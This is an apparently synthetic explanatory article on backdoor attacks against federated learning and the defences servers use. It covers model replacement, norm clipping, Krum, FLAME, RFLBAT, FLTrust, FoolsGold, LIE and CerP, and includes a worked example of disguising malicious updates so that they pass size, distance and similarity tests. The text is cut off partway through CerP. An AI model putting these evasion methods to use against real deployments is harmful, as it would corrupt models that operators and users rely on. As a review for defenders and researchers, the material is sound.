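# Backdoor attacks on federated learning that imitate honest updates, and the defences against them

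## How federated learning works and how a backdoor enters it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The text and photos that people produce on their phones are useful for training, but they are private and there are a lot of them, so each phone trains the model a little on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, *Back to the Drawing Board*, 2021).

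The arrangement also lets every participant influence the finished model. A dishonest participant can send an update that plants a hidden behaviour. The server never sees the data behind any update, so it can judge an update only by the numbers in it.

### One training round

The participants are called clients. A server coordinates them and keeps the shared model, or global model, which for present purposes is a long list of numbers (the network's weights). Training proceeds in rounds:

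1. The server picks a random set of $m$ clients and sends them the current global model $G^t$, where $t$ counts the rounds.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data for a few passes and ends up with a local model $L_i$.
3. Each client returns its update, the difference $\Delta_i = L_i - G^t$.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

McMahan and colleagues named this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If client $i$ holds $n_i$ training examples, the new global model is

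$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n_1 + \dots + n_m}\,\Delta_i .$$

Many security researchers instead give every client the equal weight $1/m$, because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. The server may also multiply the average by its own learning rate, $\eta$, which sets how far the global model moves in a round.

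These steps give the server no way to check how a client produced its update. Some systems also hide the individual updates from the server, because an update can leak information about the data that produced it. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of a round's updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this also protects an attacker, because nobody can spot an odd update or trace it to its sender without being able to read it. Defences that compare clients' updates therefore assume that the server can read each one, and Dao and colleagues include that assumption in their benchmark.

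### Why honest updates differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are usually non-IID. One person types about football and another about chemotherapy, so neither phone's data represent the population, and the model that best fits one client may fit the rest badly.

McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case of uneven data with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and divided them among 100 clients so that most clients held examples of only two digits. In one configuration, a small image network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on shuffled data and in 229 rounds on the sorted data. They argued from such results that averaging still works when clients' updates conflict. Later experimenters usually produce milder unevenness by dividing each class of images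 among the clients at random, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A lower value of the distribution's parameter, often written $\alpha$, makes the clients' data more unequal.

Honest updates already look unusual, which makes it hard for a server to detect attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. Over 100 further rounds, starting from a global model that was already 91% accurate, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one local model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The updates of different clients were also almost at right angles to each other. A server that rejected every unusual update would discard many of the clients whose unusual data were the reason for using federated learning.

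### What a backdoor is

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. An untargeted attack makes the model worse on inputs of every kind, which its owner is likely to notice. A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a particular trigger, which it gives a target label chosen by the attacker. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BadNets, the first published backdoor attack. The attacker adds a small yellow square to some training pictures of traffic signs and relabels them "speed limit". The trained model reads ordinary signs correctly but classifies any sign with the square as a speed limit sign.

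Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a feature already present in the image or sentence rather than a mark someone adds. Their image model learned to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds. Their word-prediction model learned to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker does not have to alter any inputs when the model is in use, because other people will supply ones that contain the trigger.

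Studies of these attacks commonly report two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR), sometimes called backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. A model without a backdoor can also have an ASR above zero. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a tenth of the pictures really were of birds, so an ASR of 10% for the label "bird" meant that the attack had failed.

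### Dilution, and the first answer to it

Suppose ten clients take part in a round with equal weights, and one of them has trained a backdoored model $X$. If it submits the plain difference $X - G^t$, averaging moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards $X$. With 100 clients, it moves a hundredth of the way. The other clients' updates move the model in different directions, and honest training weakens any remaining backdoor in later rounds, when the server may not select the attacker. The backdoor's strength is also not proportional to how far the model moves towards $X$. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one client poison its data and submit an unscaled update in a single round, the global model did not learn the backdoor.

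Their answer, model replacement, was to enlarge the update in advance by the factor that averaging would take away. They wrote the round as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i ,$$

with $n$ the total number of clients, selected or not. Setting the left-hand side equal to $X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t) - \sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t).$$

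The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the middle expression, but they mostly cancel out once the global model has nearly converged, so the attacker can ignore them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $n$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so the server multiplied every update by 1/100. The attacker multiplied its own update by 100 to offset this, which made the new global model approximately $X$. If the server weights clients by dataset size, the attacker instead multiplies its update by the total number of examples held by the round's clients, divided by the number it holds itself. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor in this form.

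One malicious update in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without harming main-task accuracy. The image result comes from a narrow test, 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out pictures, but the word-prediction results support it. An attacker who controlled 8 of about 80,000 clients in that task averaged 50% backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds, while poisoning the data without scaling the updates took at least fifty times as many clients. Backdoors faded as honest clients kept training. Those planted early disappeared quickly because the model was still changing substantially, while those planted near convergence tended to last.

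The method's weakness is that multiplying an update by 100 also multiplies its norm (the length of the vector) by 100, and the norm is the easiest property of an update to measure. The first defences were based on measuring it. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and found that in most rounds 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. When they capped every update's norm at 3, the attack stopped working and performance on the main task hardly fell, even though the attacker knew the cap. Because the attacker had to scale its update by a factor of about 30, the cap limited the update's norm before scaling to about 0.1.

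Model replacement is now used mostly as a baseline. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic than repeated attacks, in which malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds and the backdoor builds up. Dao and colleagues use the repeated attack as their main test, in which any malicious client the server selects during a 300-round window poisons its update.

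### What the attacker can do

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed an attacker who completely controls one or a few clients. The attacker chooses the training data and procedure, may alter the weights before submitting them, and may change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control how the server combines updates or what honest clients do. Later authors have largely kept these assumptions but disagreed about the rest of the threat model.

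Researchers disagree about where malicious clients come from. Some assume compromised clients, which are real devices with real data that the attacker has taken over. Others assume fake clients, which the attacker emulates and enrols. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, built the first poisoning attack that uses fake clients, an untargeted one, and argued that fake clients are cheaper. Taking over phones means getting past anti-malware software or paying for devices that someone else has already hijacked, whereas one computer can run many copies of an Android emulator. However, a fake client has no genuine training data, and the attacker learns nothing from it except the global models that the server sends out.

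Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found that the two assumptions had split the literature, with some papers assuming that under 1% of clients are malicious and others assuming over 10%. They consider fake clients implausible for Gboard or Siri, whose operators screen out accounts created in bulk, but plausible for applications built on third-party software. They also propose a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients.

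Averaging with honest updates dilutes a backdoor, so the attack depends on the share of clients that are malicious. If an attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and the server selects ten per round, two of the ten are malicious on average. If the attacker controls only one, it is absent from nine rounds in ten on average. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested model replacement against a server whose only defence was to cap the norm of each update. The attack success rate was 98% when 20% of clients were malicious and 0.5% when 1% were. The paper concludes that a practical attacker needs fake clients to control a large enough share, though whether anyone could reach 20% of a large deployment is disputed.

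The table sets out what four groups of authors assume.

| Work | Malicious clients | Share | Genuine task data | Knowledge of the server's defence | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Compromised | From a single client upwards | Yes | Detection method known | Clients in the same round divide one update between them |
| Lyu and colleagues (CerP) | Compromised | A small minority | Yes | None | Clients exchange their poisoned models |
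| Li and colleagues (DarkFed) | Fake | About 20% | No | None | One attacker runs every fake client |
| Dao and colleagues (BackFed) | Compromised | 10% | Yes | None | Clients share updates and triggers |

"None" in the table means that the attacker does not know which test a particular server runs. Such an attacker can still read the published defences and prepare for all the usual kinds. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023) do this in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, which introduced the CerP attack. They find that existing defences assume that training on poisoned data pushes a local model well away from where clean data would have taken it, and they design updates for which this assumption fails. In *3DFed*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2023) allow for an attacker who either compromises devices or impersonates them.

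An attacker who controls several clients can split a large change among them so that no single update stands out by its size. But clients that train towards the same backdoor tend to send similar updates, and since honest updates are nearly at right angles to each other, this similarity can reveal the group. Lyu and colleagues therefore have the malicious clients exchange models, so that each can train its own to differ from the others.

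These attacks share three aims, which DarkFed calls effectiveness, fidelity and stealthiness. Effectiveness means that triggered inputs receive the target label. Fidelity means that main-task accuracy stays where it would have been without the attack. Stealthiness means that the server accepts the malicious updates as benign. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also wanted the backdoor to survive for many rounds after the attacker's last contribution. Their plain model replacement attack met the first two aims easily but failed the third if the server measured the length of the updates. They anticipated this, and in the same paper they proposed adding a penalty to the attacker's training objective for whatever the server's detector would count as abnormal, so that training would favour a backdoored model that looked normal to the detector.

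## What the server's tests measure: size, distribution and similarity

A server that can read individual updates must judge each client almost entirely by the vector it sends. It can measure how large each vector is, how far it lies from the rest, and how closely particular vectors resemble each other. In the DarkFed paper, Li and colleagues sort existing defences into three corresponding categories: norm constraints, outlier detection and consistency detection. Each category relies on the attacker making a different kind of mistake, and each risks penalising different honest clients.

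To compare the tests, suppose a model has three weights and five clients take part in a round. Three are honest and send the updates (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), whose mean is (3, 0, 1/3). The first coordinate represents progress on the main task, and the second represents harmless variation between clients. The third controls the backdoor, though one honest client also moves it slightly. The other two clients are malicious and each send (0, 0, 12). A plain average of all five updates moves the third coordinate by 5, compared with 1/3 for the honest clients alone.

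### Magnitude: norm clipping

A magnitude test limits the length of an update. Its usual form is norm clipping, in which the server picks a bound $M$ and replaces each update by

$$\Delta_i' = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta_i\| / M\right)} .$$

Clipping leaves an update shorter than $M$ unchanged and scales a longer one down to length $M$ without changing its direction. The server could instead discard the longer updates. Sun and colleagues treat the two rules as equivalent against an attacker who knows $M$, since that attacker will never exceed it. Clipping is milder on honest clients, because a client whose unusual data produce a large update still contributes something.

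The test relies on attackers having to enlarge their updates to survive averaging, as they do in model replacement. How well it works depends on the bound $M$. In Sun and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, a bound of 3 stopped the attack, but a bound of 5 did so only when they also added a little random noise to every coordinate of the model. They offered no method for choosing either value.

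A bound that works for one system can be useless in another. Honest updates also shrink during training, so a bound that fits the early rounds is too loose later. *FTA* (2023), which introduces an attack with adaptable triggers, tested a server that recalculates the bound every round by setting aside the largest and smallest updates and averaging the norms of the rest. This weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Honest updates on FEMNIST had a norm of about 1.2 at round 10, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and the higher bound allowed malicious updates large enough to work.

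In the example, every honest update has a norm of 3.16, so a bound of 4 leaves them unchanged and shortens (0, 0, 12) to (0, 0, 4). The average now moves the third coordinate by 1.8 instead of 5. This is still more than five times as far as the honest clients would have moved it, because clipping does not change the direction of the malicious updates.

*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, adds that clipping is less effective against backdoors that use an added trigger than against those that only relabel existing data, because learning a trigger pattern lengthens the update less. Li and colleagues' experiments show that comparing clients' updates with each other can stop an attack that a magnitude test misses. Model replacement by 20% of the clients succeeded almost every time under norm clipping, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 was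 only 8.84% to 9.77% under FLAME, RFLBAT and FoolsGold, three defences that make such comparisons. The rate was 8.77% before the attack began, so these defences stopped it almost completely.

### Distribution: distance from the other updates

Distribution tests assume that honest updates lie close together and that malicious ones lie elsewhere. The oldest test discussed here comes from work on computer failures. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that distributed training cannot tolerate even one "Byzantine" machine, which may behave in any way, if the server takes a weighted average of the updates. Colluding attackers can also defeat the natural alternative, which is to adopt the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. All but one of the attackers send updates that are very far from the rest, which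 pulls the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates. The last attacker sends that centre, and the server adopts it.

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, therefore ignores distant vectors. If the server expects at most $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the round's global update. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

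The proof that Krum works requires $2f + 2 < n$, and the example shows why. With five clients and $f = 2$, each score counts only one neighbour. The two attackers sent identical vectors, so the distance between them is zero and each scores zero, while the best honest score is 2. Krum would therefore adopt (0, 0, 12) as the update for the whole system, a worse result than plain averaging. With seven clients, each attacker's score would count three neighbours, at least two of them honest, so sending identical vectors would no longer get the attackers' update chosen.

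Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, with a spread that is small compared with the length of the true gradient (the direction and rate of steepest change in the model's error). Non-IID data break the first condition. The second fails as the model converges and the gradient shrinks, and backdoors planted at that stage also last longest. Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the chosen update points, on average, roughly in the direction that reduces the model's error on the main task, and such an update can also carry a backdoor.

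Krum discards every honest update except, at best, one. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which a model trained with Krum had a test error of 10% with no attacker present, against 4% for ordinary averaging. Multi-Krum discards fewer honest updates, but it first drops those of clients with unusual data. It also needs a value for $f$, which is unknown in practice. *RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) reports tests in which 10% of clients were malicious. Multi-Krum kept the backdoor out on MNIST, but the attack success rate was close to 99% on the more uneven FEMNIST.

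#### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine a distribution test with clipping and noise. The server goes through three steps in each round:

1. It computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of updates and passes the results to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points by how densely they lie and labels the leftovers as outliers. The smallest cluster allowed must hold more than half the clients, so there can be only one. The server drops everyone outside it.
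2. It takes the median norm of all the updates, including those it has just dropped, and clips the remaining ones to that length, $S_t$.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise to the resulting model, with a standard deviation proportional to $S_t$.

Because the first step compares angles, an attacker gains nothing there by scaling up an update. Using a single large cluster addresses two weaknesses of earlier defences, which split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller. Those defences removed honest clients when nobody was attacking, and they could fail when attackers planted several different backdoors at once, because some of the poisoned models could land in the honest group.

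FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If so, the attacker cannot push the median norm above the honest range. The server discards the updates of honest clients outside the majority cluster, who could be almost half of all clients. It then clips the updates it has kept to the median of all submitted norms. About half of the submitted updates exceed that median even without an attack, and clipping shortens any of these that the server has kept.

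Nguyen and colleagues intend clustering to remove the most damaging updates and the noise to wipe out what remains. They do not claim that clustering finds every backdoored model, because an attacker controls the angle and length of its updates and can make them arbitrarily hard to detect. They prove that enough noise removes a backdoor in linear models, but rely on experiments for neural networks.

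Later defences have kept much of this design. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also searches for a cluster holding at least half the clients. It first compresses the models into fewer dimensions, because cosine similarity becomes less reliable as the number of dimensions grows.

#### RFLBAT

Wang and colleagues' own defence, RFLBAT, compresses each update much further, to two numbers. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The server removes any client whose total distance from the others in the resulting plane is more than ten times the median. It then sorts the rest into clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres.

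The server then goes back to the full-length updates to decide which cluster is honest. It measures how similar the updates in each cluster are to one another and keeps the cluster whose updates are *least* alike. Wang and colleagues reason that attackers share a goal and so resemble each other more than honest clients do. After a second, stricter check for outliers, the server averages the remaining updates.

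This choice does not depend on which group is larger, so RFLBAT can in principle work even when most clients are malicious. With 90% of clients malicious and IID data, the attack success rate on MNIST was about 0.5% under RFLBAT and nearly 100% under Multi-Krum and FoolsGold. However, RFLBAT also excludes honest clients who end up in a cluster that the server does not pick. It lost up to 3% of main-task accuracy on FEMNIST, and when tested on MNIST with different data splits, it did worst where the clients' data were most unequal.

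In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the defence worked slightly better when the malicious updates stood out. They tested it against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which cuts a trigger into pieces and trains a different group of malicious clients on each piece. On FEMNIST, the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time when the malicious clients multiplied their updates by 100, and 4.1% when they did not scale them. Main-task accuracy was also lower without scaling, at 66.1% compared with 68.6%. On MNIST, where Wang and colleagues plotted the compressed updates, the unscaled malicious ones lay close to the honest ones. They attribute the difference in results to a few malicious clients entering the chosen cluster while some honest clients fell outside it.

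#### Other points of reference: a client's past and a trusted update

The tests so far judge a client by the other clients in the same round. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, judge each client by its own history. They treat an update as a gradient $g_i^t$, computed on client $i$'s data at the global model $w_t$. If the client is honest and its data have not changed, its gradient should change only because the global model has moved. The server can therefore predict the new gradient from the last one:

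$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) .$$

Here $\hat H^t$ approximates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The server measures the distance between the predicted and the actual gradient, normalises it across clients and averages it over recent rounds to give each client a suspicion score. If the scores fall into more than one group, the server splits the clients in two, removes those with the higher scores and restarts training. This consistency check, as Zhang and colleagues call it, compares each client with its own past, whereas the consistency tests described below compare clients with each other.

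FLDetector assumes that attackers invent their updates instead of computing them normally. It also needs the same clients to return round after round, which suits a group of hospitals better than millions of phones. Zhang and colleagues report accurate detection, including of attacks designed against FLDetector, but later tests were less favourable. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) attributes its failures partly to the server's use of one Hessian for every client, which makes the prediction poor for honest clients with unusual data. The paper also faults the averaging of scores over past rounds, because a client that turns malicious still benefits from its earlier good behaviour. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often misidentified clients, and attributed this to non-IID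 data. Both teams were proposing rival methods, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but the shared Hessian is a simplification that Zhang and colleagues themselves describe.

Cao and colleagues' FLTrust gives the server a standard of its own. The operator collects a small, clean "root" dataset, and in every round the server trains on it and obtains a trusted update $\Delta_0$. Each client then receives a trust score $T_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$. The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

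$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i .$$

Setting negative cosines to zero keeps an update that points the wrong way from being added to the sum with its sign reversed. The rescaling serves the same purpose as a magnitude test.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority because it does not judge updates by how typical they are. With fewer than 100 root examples, Cao and colleagues used it to train models as accurate as unattacked ones while between 40% and 60% of clients were malicious and adapting to the defence. However, those adaptive attacks came from a framework for untargeted poisoning and were meant to ruin the model's accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how well FLTrust resists a backdoor that does not reduce accuracy.

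The method also works only if the root data resemble the clients' data reasonably well. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that holding clean data on the server goes against the privacy that justifies federated learning. If an honest client's update is nearly at right angles to the trusted one, small differences in the client's data determine whether the update gets a little weight or none.

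### Similarity: clients that agree too closely

Consistency tests rely on malicious clients resembling one another, the same likeness that RFLBAT uses to choose its cluster. FoolsGold compares updates by cosine similarity and gives less weight in the average to clients that repeatedly send similar ones. It does not exclude any client outright or assume that most clients are honest. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSight checks whether the submitted models activate their neurons in the same way. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that DeepSight examines the parameters of the output layer and estimates how uniform the training data behind an update were, then separates the updates with classifiers and clustering.

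These tests put ordinary honest clients at risk, because two people who write similar messages will train similar updates, and a server running FoolsGold may treat them as colluding attackers. Wang and colleagues compared five methods on FEMNIST with half or more of the clients malicious. FoolsGold gave the lowest main-task accuracy, and they suspect that it had reduced the weights of honest clients. A single malicious client has no accomplice to resemble, so a test of similarity between clients gives the server no reason to suspect it.

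Wang and colleagues found that FoolsGold worked less well on MNIST when clients' data were uneven, even though uneven data should help it by making honest clients less alike. With 10% of clients malicious, FoolsGold stopped the attack when the data were IID but let it succeed 27.5% of the time when they were not. The uneven split varied both the amount of data and the classes per client, and Wang and colleagues suggest that both affected the updates. FoolsGold seems to need a particular kind of diversity among honest clients, and the server cannot check whether that diversity is present.

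### Passing all three tests

Distribution tests penalise clients that differ from the others, while consistency tests penalise clients that are too similar, so an attacker who passes one kind can easily fail the other. For example, Lyu and colleagues report that DBA's malicious clients get past FoolsGold because they learn different pieces of the trigger and so differ enough from one another, but that splitting the trigger by hand can push their models far from the honest ones, and that the attack fails against Krum.

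The two attackers in the example have to abandon (0, 0, 12) because its cosine similarity to the honest mean is only 0.11. Suppose both send (3, 0, 2) instead, which copies the honest movement in the first coordinate and adds a moderate backdoor component. This update has a norm of 3.6, under the clipping bound of 4, and its cosine similarity to the honest mean is 0.89. But a consistency test can pick out the two updates because they are identical and have a cosine similarity of 1 to each other, while pairs of honest updates have similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

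They can correct this by varying their updates in the coordinate where honest updates vary harmlessly. One sends (3, 1, 2) and the other sends (3, −1, 2). Each update now has a norm of 3.7 and a cosine of 0.86 to the honest mean. The cosine between the two is also 0.86, in the middle of the honest range. If the server runs Krum configured for one attacker, it gives each of them a score of 6, the same as two of the three honest clients.

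The disguised update (3, 1, 2) passes only a loose threshold. Its cosine with the honest update (3, −1, 0) is 0.68, lower than for any honest pair, so a server that required at least 0.75 would detect it. That threshold would also exclude any honest client whose data were slightly more unusual than those of these three. Hu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in Scope, an earlier defence with a fixed sensitivity setting. A high setting misclassifies honest clients with unusual data, and a low one misses stealthy attackers. Defences that use more statistics, or finer ones, are meant to avoid this trade-off.

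The attackers' gain from the disguise depends on how the server combines the five updates. The table shows how far the third coordinate moves under three methods. The FLTrust result assumes that the server's trusted update equals the honest mean.

| Malicious updates | Plain average | Clipping to norm 4 | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three honest clients only) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0, 0, 12) twice | 5 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
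| (3, 0, 2) twice | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| (3, 1, 2) and (3, −1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The crude attack is stronger than imitation against a server that only clips, but imitation is stronger once the server takes direction into account. FLTrust gives the crude updates a trust score of 0.11 and the varied pair 0.86, so the pair moves the backdoor coordinate further although each of its updates contains far less of the backdoor. FLAME would widen the gap if its clustering admitted the pair. It would drop the crude updates, leaving 0.33, while clipping the varied pair to the median norm would leave 0.88 before the noise is added.

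Imitating honest updates makes an attack weaker. On an undefended server, the imitators achieve a movement of 1, compared with 5 for the crude attack, so they would need about five rounds to match what it did in one, and more if honest training partly reversed their progress between rounds. Tighter thresholds weaken the attack further because they leave less room for the third coordinate. A defence can therefore help without detecting anyone, if it makes the remaining backdoor too weak to outlast honest training.

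Unlike the updates in the example, real ones have millions of coordinates, and no single coordinate controls the backdoor. Honest updates are almost at right angles to each other after the first few rounds, so an imitator would have to aim for cosines near 0, well below the example's 0.86, and a server would find it harder to detect a dense cluster of honest updates. Real attackers also usually cannot read the honest updates before choosing their own, as the attackers in the example could, so they have to produce a suitable update by training and can only estimate what the honest ones look like.

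## Keeping the change small: penalties in the training loss and tuned triggers (CerP)

An attacker who trains a model to produce a disguised update can adjust the loss function, which defines the training goal, and the trigger, which affects how much the model has to learn. The early attacks adjusted only the loss, adding a penalty for differing from what an honest client would send, so that the trained model would contain the backdoor but stay close to normal. CerP, published in 2023, also adjusts the trigger, and its own experiments suggest that the trigger matters more than the penalties.

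### Early penalties

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their version constrain-and-scale. The malicious client trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples and minimises

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{ano}} .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on the mixture, and $\ell_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector, which the attacker is assumed to know. A lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on $\ell_{\text{ano}}$. The client then scales up its update as in model replacement. Against a server that checks only the length of updates, a simpler method worked better, in which the attacker trains without any penalty and then scales the update to exactly the length the server permits. Unconstrained training enlarges the weights that matter most to the backdoor, so the scaling afterwards matters less.

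Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, considered a server that makes two checks. It adds each update to the global model on its own and flags the client if the resulting accuracy is much lower than that of a model built from everyone else's updates. It also checks whether the update's distances from the others fall outside the range that is normal among honest clients. Their attacker controlled one client in ten, all with IID data, and wanted the global model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This is an easier goal than a backdoor, which has to work on any input that carries the trigger. The attacker chose its update $\Delta$ to minimise

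$$\lambda\,\ell_{\text{target}} + \ell_{\text{main}} + \rho\,\big\|\Delta - \bar\Delta^{\,t-1}\big\| .$$

The first term is the loss on the sandal picture with its false label, the second is the ordinary loss on the client's own data, and the third keeps the update close to $\bar\Delta^{\,t-1}$, the average of the other clients' updates in the previous round. The attacker cannot see the current round's updates, but it can work out the previous average by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the global model. The factor $\lambda$ enlarges only the malicious part of the objective, whereas model replacement enlarges the whole update.

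Without the last two terms, the attacker's model was never within 10% of the global model's accuracy, so the accuracy check would have caught it every time. With those terms, the model passed in 10 of 15 rounds. Bhagoji and colleagues then had the attacker alternate between steps that reduced the malicious loss and steps that reduced the other two terms. The distances between its updates and the honest ones then followed the normal range throughout training, and Krum, the rule that adopts the most central update, selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The disguise slowed the attack. At the second time step, the global model gave the false label with a confidence of 0.17, compared with 0.63 for the undisguised attack. By the fourth, the figures were 0.88 and 0.99.

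### Hiding within the spread of honest weights (LIE)

A fixed penalty on distance treats all weights alike, although honest clients agree closely on some weights and differ widely on others. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses this difference in an attack now usually called LIE. For each weight $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the values that honest clients will send, then keeps its own value within $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$.

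The largest safe $z$ comes from a calculation about the trimmed mean, a defence that handles each weight separately and averages only the values nearest the median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same value, somewhat above the mean. They need two honest clients to send even higher values, because 26 of the 50 values will then be at or above theirs and the median will fall on the malicious value. Two clients in 50 are 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers can use $z = 1.75$.

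An attacker who only wants to ruin the model moves every weight to the edge of this range. To plant a backdoor, the attacker starts from the estimated mean and trains on backdoor examples, with a penalty on each weight's movement measured in units of $z\sigma_j$. The attacker then clips any weight still outside the range back into it, and every malicious client submits the result.

Baruch and colleagues tested this with 12 malicious clients out of 51, IID data and a range of only a fifth of a standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 80.7% under the trimmed mean, 95.1% under Krum and 84.3% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then takes a trimmed mean of them. With plain averaging, it was 7.3%. Averaging diluted the small malicious change with 39 honest updates, while the defences discarded many of the honest updates and kept the malicious ones because they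 lay near the centre. The attack also lowered main-task accuracy from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% under the three defences.

The attacker can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the models its own clients have trained, without seeing any honest update. This works if those clients are a fair sample of all clients, as they are when data are IID. If data are non-IID, a few malicious clients may have a mean far from the honest one on many weights, and a spread that is too wide or too narrow. An update can then stay inside the estimated range and still be an outlier. If the estimated range is too narrow, it may exclude the changes needed for the backdoor. The method therefore depends on IID data, although Baruch and colleagues had thought non-IID data would help attackers because most defences assume IID data.

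Lyu and colleagues, who introduced CerP, ran LIE as a baseline on non-IID data from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LIE's success rate was 0.98% under Krum and 37.67% under Bulyan. The dataset, the network and the number of attackers all differed from the earlier test, so non-IID data may not account for the whole drop. Dilution probably explains some of LIE's other failures in their experiments, such as its 8.94% success rate under a defence that only adds noise, since LIE had also failed under plain averaging with IID data. LIE has a separate weakness against FoolsGold because its malicious clients all send the same update, and FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients that send similar ones. LIE's success rate under FoolsGold was 0.92%.

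### CerP's objective

In CerP, each malicious client compares its poisoned model with one it could have trained honestly from the same data, rather than estimating what other clients will send. The client can compute this reference exactly, and it reflects the client's own data, so the comparison makes sense whether or not data are IID.

Let $S$ be the malicious clients in a round, $L_i$ the model that client $i$ submits, $L_i^{\text{nor}}$ the model it would have obtained without the trigger, $\tau$ the trigger and $\hat y$ the target label. CerP looks for the models and the trigger that together minimise

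$$\sum_{i \in S}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(L_i;\,x,\,y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell(L_i;\,x+\tau,\,\hat y)\Big] + \alpha \sum_{i \in S}\big\|L_i - L_i^{\text{nor}}\big\| + \beta \sum_{i,i' \in S}\cos(L_i, L_{i'}),$$

subject to $\|\tau - \tau_0\| \le \varphi$.

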